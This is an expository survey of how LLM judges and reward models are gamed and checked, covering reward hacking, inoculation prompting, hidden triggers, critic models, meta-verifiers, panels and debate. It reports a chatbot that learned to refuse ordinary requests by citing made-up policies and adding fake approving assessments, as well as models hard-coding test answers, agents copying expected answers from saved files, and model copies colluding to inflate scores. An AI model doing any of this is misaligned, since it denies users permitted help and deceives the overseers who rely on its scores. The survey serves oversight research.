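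Non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and scores, and were then rewarded for matching the scores. The judges supplied the rewards for training three small chatbots, and gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests.

With non-reasoning judges, most chatbots eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell, as in earlier experiments. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

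Ordinary agreement tests would not have predicted the difference. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold scores of the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
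| 8B, reasoning, not taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Training with the judge that agreed most with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers led to reward hacking, while training with the one that agreed least didn't seem to. A developer who chose between them by agreement would have picked the wrong one, at least by the gold standard's scores.

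But when the researchers read answers from the Llama chatbot trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It justified each refusal with a made-up policy and added a fake assessment approving the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected did this. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, already contained rules against such manipulation because the researchers had seen it in early trials. Even after they rewrote the instructions to describe this specific pattern, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

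Other judges were vulnerable too. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, the same chatbot scored 89.6% for creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama chatbot, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, used a similar strategy to score 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3.

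In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a falling gold score revealed that the chatbot was exploiting the proxy, but here the gold score did not reveal the exploitation. Liu and colleagues found that the high scores depended on imitating the gold standard's reasoning. A likely explanation is that a closer copy of a judge also copies its blind spots, so whatever misleads the copy also misleads the original.

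Liu and colleagues aimed to produce chatbots that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, and the refusing chatbot met that goal. People judged it a failure by a different standard, that an answer should do what the user asked.

A chatbot with 8 billion parameters found this strategy by trial and error while training against a judge half its size, and the strategy worked on much stronger judges that the chatbot had never trained against. The experiment doesn't show that every reasoning judge ends up rewarding such answers. The two chatbots built on Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are both 2025 models, so newer judges may resist the strategy.

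### The same behaviour under different instructions

Suppose a developer knows that a reward model overrates confident advice about medicines but lacks the resources to fix it. The developer could leave the scores unchanged and add the instruction "Answer with complete confidence, whatever the evidence" to each question during training, then omit it when the chatbot is in use. The chatbot might then learn to sound certain when told to, without learning to do so whenever it discusses medicines.

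This technique is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in four settings where the training data taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one, they trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the visible test and failed on other inputs. For the inoculated version, they kept the same solutions but added an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test.

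When tested without that instruction, the inoculated model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tried, it solved more problems than before training, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. It could still learn correct Python and the task format from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so using different prompts in training and testing doesn't fully explain the effect.

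In another setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in the training data. A model told during training to rate such reviews higher relied on this false pattern less afterwards. Instructions that strongly produced a bad habit before training usually reduced it most when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the comparison worked.

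The wording of the instruction could matter a great deal. In a test of whether a model agrees with wrong answers to arithmetic problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", so a developer would have to test each instruction. These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate fixed examples, rather than reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for its own answers.

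In November 2025, Anthropic tried inoculation in reinforcement learning of the kind it uses for Claude, as summarised in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models that learned to cheat on their tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation, which meant presenting cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the technique in training Claude.

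The proposed explanation is that a model's original training text links cheating with bad character in general. If the prompt permits the cheating, the model can earn the reward without behaving like someone who breaks rules. Even when the code is the same, the model seems to generalise from whether writing it broke the instructions.

Brandom objects that rewards can't by themselves determine what counts as correct. Here, the reward also didn't determine what the model learned. A developer who read every reward in the training log still couldn't tell whether the model had learned to cheat, to cheat when told to, or to ignore what people want.

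### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model that learns to misbehave when the prompt permits it might also misbehave when a prompt only resembles that permission. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculating instruction. The resulting models behaved well on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions, such as one to be a maximally truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave such answers.

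In an experiment with a hidden persona, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous biographical answers that matched Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of the biographical examples, the model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler in 31% of answers. Adding an inoculation instruction during training, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten trained models. When the researchers repeated that instruction at test time, the rate rose to close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

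Unlike the models in these experiments, Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering. These differences seem to matter, and Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately on models trained to give false answers to trivia questions.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers when the training instruction is repeated |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
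| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers, with reasoning | 3.1% |

Both features reduced the effect, but neither removed it. Users are also unlikely to type the training instruction, and after learning from its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under the harmless and opposite instructions. So the evidence shows that a clean result on standard questions can't rule out hidden triggers, but not that inoculation leaves Claude with them. Dubiński and colleagues leave tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

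Rewarding good behaviour afterwards has a similar weakness. In Anthropic's experiments, later safety training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. The models had learned from the later rewards how to behave in a chat, and this only partly carried over to other work.

### Correct outcomes and the reasoning behind them

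Judges that reward bad answers can teach a model bad habits, but *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an experiment in which even a perfect judge didn't prevent them. Ariana Azarbal, who ran it, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special exception for the faulty test, which counted as a hack.

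Azarbal first told the model to pass the tests even if this required a special case, and that it would not be rewarded otherwise. Under this instruction it hacked 28% of the time. She then used a judge model to keep only honest solutions and checked many of the results by hand, catching two or three hacks the judge had missed. She trained a copy of GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with the instruction removed, a change called recontextualisation. This copy hacked significantly more than the original model. A copy trained on the same examples with the instruction left in hacked less.

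The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest solutions. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the code. Without the instruction in the prompt, the model learned to focus on the tests even in ordinary problems, instead of only in response to such a request.

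Recontextualised training raised the hack rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. Those two models presumably learned more from the honest solutions than from the suspicious reasoning. In every model tested, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

The sample is small, and the effect appeared on one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The post says this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Nobody had trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the explanation. The 146 examples may also include an undetected hack, but the multiple-choice version produced the same effect and needed no judge to identify hacks.

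Dubiński and colleagues describe how Azarbal and others later used recontextualisation in the opposite direction. They collected answers written under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them as if the instructions had permitted it. This taught the model to behave well even when a prompt permits misbehaviour. In both directions, the training examples could be faultless, and what the model learned depended on the difference between the prompt used to generate an answer and the prompt paired with it in training.

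It isn't enough for a judge model to give correct verdicts on final answers. If a chatbot advises against ibuprofen because it reasons that a warning will probably score well with the grader, rewarding the advice strengthens that reasoning too.

### Whether a trained model aims at its reward

Alex Turner, who mentored Azarbal's project, had suggested that perfect labels might still fail. He sees the result as support for his 2022 argument, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner compares reward to a chisel because each reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and repeated rewards shape what the model does. A model can therefore score highly without trying to earn reward, although people often picture reward as a prize the model is trying to win.

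He illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, yet people act on desires that tended to produce children in the past, rather than trying to have as many children as possible. Likewise, a chatbot rewarded for warning about bleeding may simply have become disposed to give such warnings. If someone removed the reward model, the chatbot wouldn't try to find it.

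Readers of Azarbal's post disputed how much it supports Turner's claim. Oliver Daniels replied that researchers had long discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another reader distinguished a model's written reasoning from the internal computation that actually caused its answer, which is what Turner's claim is about. Training on a written line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but it might do so through a different computation. Azarbal's experiment supports the claim about written reasoning much better than the one about internal causes.

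Turner's argument also doesn't rule out a model aiming at its reward. Models can reason about what a grader will accept, as one of Azarbal's examples clearly shows. GPT-4o-mini had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers, but one test gave 10 as the right answer when one of the numbers was 30. The model's reasoning included how to make the function match the tests, but the function it then wrote was correct.

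But the instruction had mentioned tests and rewards, so such reasoning shows only that a model can take a grader into account when prompted to, not that it wants reward for its own sake. The approving text that Liu and colleagues found is harder to explain without the judge, because it is useless to the user. But the chatbots in that study didn't write out any reasoning, so a habit reinforced by rewards would look the same as a plan to deceive the judge.

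Changing the judge could help show whether a chatbot praises itself to raise its score or out of habit. Suppose the developer tells the chatbot that the new judge penalises self-praise. A chatbot that aims at the score should stop praising itself at once, while one acting from habit should continue until new rewards train the habit away. The difference matters for oversight because a chatbot that aims at the score may behave well only where it expects to be graded. The present evidence supports Turner's warning against inferring a model's goal from its reward, but it doesn't establish how often training produces a model whose goal is reward.

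### Learning arbitrary norms from exclusion

Some rules exist only because a group enforces them, and a newcomer has to infer them from how the group reacts. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this in *Reading the Room*. One co-author is Gillian Hadfield, whose account of order through coordinated penalties is also the basis for the fruit-harvesting experiment.

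The newcomer was a small Gemma model that answered difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two agents run by GPT-5-nano. Seeing the other agents' reasoning improved the newcomer's accuracy, but they shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms were deliberately silly so that the newcomer couldn't know them from its training. One required a check mark in every message, and another required the invented word "drendal" in place of "and".

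A newcomer that only had a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when using Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a component that edited each message to fit the norm before the newcomer sent it. Averaged over the different designs, messages followed the norm 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B ran this component, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5-nano.

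The results also depended on the norm. Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase worked 61% of the time, but using a word an exact number of times worked 17% of the time. With one combination of model and design, messages followed a rule to begin with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed a rule to begin with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The two rules have the same structure and penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

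The most successful design overall, averaging 61%, edited messages to resemble those of the other agents. It did not use the refusals, so its success is evidence of imitation rather than of learning from sanctions. To separate the two, Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm required a particular symbol, but individual agents also habitually included a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component classified all four as compulsory.

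In general, the better a component followed the true norm, the more it also copied irrelevant habits. Designs that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied these habits less, but still copied them. Such copying isn't necessarily a mistake. If it carries no penalty, a newcomer that copies everything succeeds, and no refusal reveals which parts were unnecessary.

The researchers therefore gave copying a downside. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable studies copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half, apparently because the habits used up the space needed for the answer and the norm.

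This experiment never changed the newcomer's parameters, so it doesn't directly measure what a model learns from rewards in training. Training also provides many thousands of scores, which could distinguish a norm from a habit if the examples vary enough.

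## Experiments with critics and with judges of judges

A chatbot trained by Liu and colleagues learned to refuse ordinary requests and approve its own refusals, and gpt-oss-120b gave it high scores. The researchers found the problem only by reading the answers. Nobody can read all of a chatbot's answers, so developers have tried using critic models to point out faults to human readers, and other models to check a judge's verdicts. This doesn't end the regress that Brandom takes from Wittgenstein, because the checker can be wrong too. It could still make verdicts more reliable, provided the checker catches the judge's mistakes and somebody can tell that it does.

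### Criticism that a reader can test

CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI built in 2024, quotes a passage of code and describes what is wrong with it, whereas a low score leaves the programmer to find the fault. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only in the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT wrote that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass this test. A programmer can confirm this without trusting CriticGPT by trying the path "/safedir2/passwords.txt".

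A reader can check only the faults a critic reports. If a critic finds nothing wrong with answer B, which gives bad advice about ibuprofen, that verdict is as hard to check as a score of 2.1.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which it then used to train CriticGPT by RLHF. Most of the rankings concerned planted bugs, and raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug.

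CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Raters who didn't know the source of a critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. A contractor had already noticed each of ChatGPT's mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about whether the models catch faults that people overlook.

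CriticGPT also reported more imaginary and trivial faults than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false alarms. OpenAI could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it quoted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

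Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented faults. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. The model found most of the faults and the reviewers removed unfounded claims, which fits the idea that a critique is useful because people can check it.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Reviewers may also have accepted some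 bad criticisms. But CriticGPT had trained mainly on code, and most of the answers in this test weren't code, so the result still suggests that a critic can find real faults outside its speciality.

OpenAI didn't test whether training a chatbot with the help of these critiques would make it write better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent biases of its own.

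### Checking whether the reported faults are real

A model that has to match an expert's score can do so while giving false reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this in a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They began with a verifier, a critic model that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. Experts had scored a set of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if there were minor errors, and 0 if there was a fatal one. In training, the verifier earned

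reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

If an expert gives a proof 0 because its third step is wrong, a verifier that also gives it 0 but blames a correct fifth step still earns the full reward of 1.

So experts also scored a sample of the verifier's analyses from 0 to 1, based on whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's score. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's prediction. If the meta-verifier gives 0 to an analysis that wrongly faults the fifth step, the verifier now earns nothing.

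The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the gain could come from flawed analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly. New marks from experts would have been better evidence.

The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs, the generator. At first, the generator tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. If a proof deserves a score of 0, the generator earns 0.24 for accurately reporting the flaw and nothing for rating the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

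These incentives depend on the verifier being right. If the verifier misses the flaw and scores the proof 1, the generator can earn 1 for calling the proof perfect, but at most 0.76 for reporting the flaw. Training would then reward the generator for hiding the flaws that the verifier misses.

As the proofs became harder to mark, DeepSeek automated the labelling as well. The verifier produced several analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked it several times, and the fault counted as real if most of the checks confirmed it. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a 1. Otherwise, it received the lowest score that any analysis had given it, provided that enough analyses with that score had their faults confirmed. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels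 replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give a figure.

The procedure relies on the fact that confirming an error someone has pointed out, such as a wrong step in a long proof, is easier than finding it. Shao and colleagues found that models also needed fewer examples to learn to confirm errors. This is the best reason to think a second layer can help, since a model may become reliable at the easier task first. The advantage applies only to faults that an analysis reports, so the meta-verifier has nothing to examine when no analysis finds any.

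For the final competition results, DeepSeek went back to human grading and had mathematicians mark the system's best proofs. They judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human entrant scored 90. On every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These marks are much stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because the mathematicians took no part in the training loop that produced the proofs.

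### A model that grades its own grading

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, answers questions, judges the answers, and then judges its own judgments. Neither kind of judging relies on experts.

For each question, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times on a five-point scale. The average grades determine which answer to prefer in training. Because the model overrates long answers, the researchers pick a short answer from the top of the range as the good example and a long one from the bottom as the bad example. The model then takes the answer whose 11 grades varied the most and compares its gradings in pairs, deciding which applied the marking scheme better. It sees every pair in both orders, to reduce the advantage of coming first. The best and worst gradings are used to train the model as a judge, just as the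 good and bad answers are used to train it as a writer. The researchers repeat the cycle four times but train the model's judging only in the first two rounds.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the third role reached 35.5%. Of the 16.5 points gained, about 2.5 came from preparatory training on human rankings of answers, about 10 from the model judging its own answers, and about 4 from it judging its own judgments.

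A GPT-4 model judged these comparisons, so the figures show that a model from a different family preferred the new answers. That is better than having Llama grade its own answers, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were right. The paper describes the method as working without human supervision, though the preparatory training used human rankings to teach the model to judge.

Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, survey this and three other projects. They note that the Llama judge gave too many high marks, still favoured answers in one position, and improved little at judging answers it hadn't written. Its agreement with people also improved less in the later rounds. They conclude that using models to judge models "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

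The conclusion is an assessment of a small literature rather than a measured result, and one of the surveyed projects counts partly against it. In that project, a panel of models scored 350 judgments and discarded those below a threshold. Measured against correct labels, the precision of the remaining judgments was over 15% higher than that of the full set, so filtering for good reasoning evidently removed some false verdicts.

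Both observations make sense if a second judge mainly catches errors where the first judge's reasoning conflicts with its verdict. For example, a judge might write that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, and then pass answer B anyway. A second model can detect that contradiction without any information about either drug. If the judge instead writes that the combination is safe and passes answer B, the second model will object only if it has correct information about the drugs. Checking for consistency will therefore help a lot in a field where most false verdicts come with muddled reasons, but not where the judge is confidently and coherently wrong.

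### Panels whose members make the same mistakes

A developer could also have several models vote. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong if exactly two judges err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

The panel is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single judge. If the three judges make identical errors, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge, but costs the developer three times as much.

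The developer can easily miss the difference, because identical judges always agree. Unanimity is strong evidence when the judges are independent. All three are then right 51.2% of the time and all wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is wrong in about 1.5% of cases, compared with 20% for identical judges.

Real panels probably fall somewhere between identical and independent judges. If three judges behaved identically on half the answers and independently on the other half, the panel would be wrong 15.2% of the time. Adding judges would help only with the independent half, so even a panel of a thousand would be wrong about 10% of the time.

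Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Like kappa, their measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which they calculate from the two models' accuracies. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

They then had nine judge models mark answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is expected, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With the models' true accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

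As a judge, the large Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). Goel and colleagues show that using a different model as the judge, to avoid self-preference, doesn't guarantee an independent judge. They also found that the mistakes of leading models were becoming more alike as the models improved. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a developer who assumes that today's judges err independently needs evidence for it.

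Repeated runs of one model have the same limit. If each of DeepSeek's 64 checks independently had a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model never recognises that kind of flaw, all 64 checks will miss it.

### Scores that depend on one another

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, propose a panel in which the judges are also the candidates. Their aim is to rank models on qualities such as kindness, for which no answer key exists. Two models respond to a question, and a third decides which response better fits a written constitution, without knowing who wrote them. From many such comparisons, the researchers estimate a weight T_ij for each pair of models, which expresses how strongly judge i favours model j. Each judge's weights add up to 1. The score of model j is then

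t_j = Σ t_i · T_ij, summed over all judges i.

A high-scoring model's votes count for more, and its score in turn depends on all the models' votes. Despite this circularity, the scores have a single solution. Suppose model 1 gives 0.6 of its vote to itself and 0.4 to model 2, while model 2 gives 0.2 to model 1 and 0.8 to itself. If both votes counted equally, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6. Weighting each model's vote by its score then gives new scores of 0.36 and 0.64. With repetition, the scores settle at one-third and two-thirds.

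Even a unique solution may be incorrect. The method assumes that a model that follows the constitution more closely is also better at judging whether other models follow it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking, since a plain speaker may not be especially good at recognising other plain speakers.

In the first test of the method, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared responses for kindness. The models' judgments agreed with each person's about as closely as people's judgments agreed with one another's. The sample was small, though, and kindness is one of the qualities for which the assumption is most plausible. The second test used graduate-level science questions with an answer key. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking of the models was fairly close to the true one, with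 93 of the 105 pairs in the right order, but it put the third-best model eighth and the fourth-best first.

The science result is impressive for a method that uses no labels. Its success probably depends on how the errors were distributed. Correct answers to a multiple-choice question all fall on the same option, while wrong answers may be spread across the other three, so a consensus tends to form around the correct answer. If most of the models had learned the same mistake, the formula would have given the highest scores to the models that made it most consistently.

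A group of models can also create a false consensus. Chang and colleagues added up to five copies of a model with instructions to include the word "plebeian" in their responses and to favour any response that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the three ordinary models hardly moved relative to one another. The copies didn't always follow the instructions, and the researchers expect that copies that did so more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

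On its own, a consensus of this kind shows only how the models rate one another. To add an outside view, the researchers propose giving chosen people a fixed share of the votes that the models can't reduce. In the example with two models, if a person with half the total weight favours model 1 by 0.9 to 0.1, model 1's score rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and it takes the lead. The outcome then depends on who that person is and who set their share at half, which Coyne also asks about human annotators.

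### Debate before a weaker judge

If the models being judged know more than the judge, the judge may learn something from hearing them disagree. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

A more capable consultant can make its judge less accurate. Suppose consultants argue for the right answer half the time. If a judge accepts a weak consultant's answer 70% of the time when the answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, the judge is correct in 65% of cases. If a stronger consultant raises those rates to 90% and 75%, the judge's accuracy falls to 57.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and made more mistakes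 as a result. In a debate, the stronger opponent might expose the false claims.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy about factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. The study also used language models as judges, giving them the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After debates, these models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

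The most recent results are less favourable to model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p ≈ 0.03). Human accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that gain was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). For weaker language models, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to a decline, with no comparable benefit in most settings.

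The two studies are consistent because the earlier figures compare how accurate models and people were after a debate, while the later ones compare how much each gained from it. A model might judge COVID-19 claims well because it had already learned the facts in training. The gain matters more for oversight, because developers want to use debate on questions that the judge can't answer alone. Human judges in the 2026 experiment were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

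In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge decides whether a stronger model's answer deserves a reward, which is the use of judges that matters most for training. The judge sees either the answer alone, a consultant's argument, or a debate, and the paper concludes that debate helps. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded more often than the alternatives for a given gap in skill, but every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

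### Where the checking ends

Every one of these arrangements has a last step that nothing further reviews, and they differ in what that step consults.

| Arrangement | What the last step consults | What a person or a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and human reviewer | A fault described in words | Whether the fault is real, for instance by running the code |
| Meta-verifier, early rounds | Experts' marks for proofs and analyses | The marks and the proofs themselves |
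| Meta-verifier, last two rounds | The meta-verifier's own verdicts | A sample of the labels |
| Meta-rewarding | The model's preference among its own gradings | Nothing within the procedure |
| Panel of models | The majority | The panel's error rate, given some correct labels |
| Models that score one another | The models' consensus | Nothing, unless people get a share of the votes |
| Debate | The judge's decision | Claims that a debater supports with a source or a calculation |

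Debate is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose one debater recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and the other quotes the warning in the drug's leaflet. A human judge can settle the argument by checking the leaflet, which neither debater wrote. If the debaters only trade assurances about what experts believe, the judge's decision rests on little more than an impression of which debater sounds more credible.

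In mathematics, checking can end without anyone having to judge the steps. DeepSeek's system writes proofs in ordinary language, which only a careful reader can check. If it wrote them in a formal language, a program could check every step, and a proof that failed would be rejected no matter how many judge models approved it. A person would still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

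## Judge models in use: field reports, incidents and rules

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that simple programs should be able to overrule judge models in commercial software, as a proof checker can in mathematics. Wahi bases this argument on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites the instructions for a task, a judge model scores the results, and the software keeps the highest-scoring instructions. The models' parameters never change, but the judge's verdicts still determine how the system behaves.

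### Failures in a self-improving system

Wahi used ten sets of test cases. Nine consist of legal and commercial documents, such as contract clauses that may break a company's rules. In the tenth, a judge model rates 54 directories of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness.

In an early version of the code-rating system, an optimiser model was used to rewrite the judge's instructions so that the judge's ratings would come closer to the reference ratings. The judge's average error started at 0.96 points. The optimiser then replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose with no ratings in it, and the software that read its output recorded a 3 for every quality instead of reporting an error. The average error fell to 0.92, so the software promoted the empty instructions as the best version.

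A constant score can beat a real judge in this way when the judge is too generous. Suppose experts rate five programs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.4 points, while giving every program a 3 would produce an average error of 0.6.

In another case, the labels were wrong because a program assigned them by searching human reviewers' comments for a particular phrase. When the phrase was missing, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. One agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

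Some agents cheated more directly, by opening saved results during the test and copying the expected answers. On one set of 47 cases they scored 47, while the same system scored 32 (68.1%) without access to files. The perfect score exposed the cheating because the expected answer to one case was wrong. It treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no honest reader would report. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases like this, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

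None of these three failures began with poor judgement by the judge model. A careful lawyer marking the same answers against the same faulty labels would have made the same mistakes. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries, and only four concern the judge's own bias. In one of those four, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive.

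Wahi also tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rewrites left it matching the reference rating on 23 to 25 of the 54 directories, compared with 25 at the start. A fifth change, which required the judge to write its reasons before its score, raised this to 28. Wahi concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value. A gain of three directories is weak evidence for this, especially as each figure comes from a single run.

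### A program that can overrule the judge

In PROCTOR, the system that Wahi now uses, one model diagnoses a failure and a second drafts a change to the instructions. A third, called the Teacher, approves or rejects the draft. None of them can apply the change. The software applies it only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

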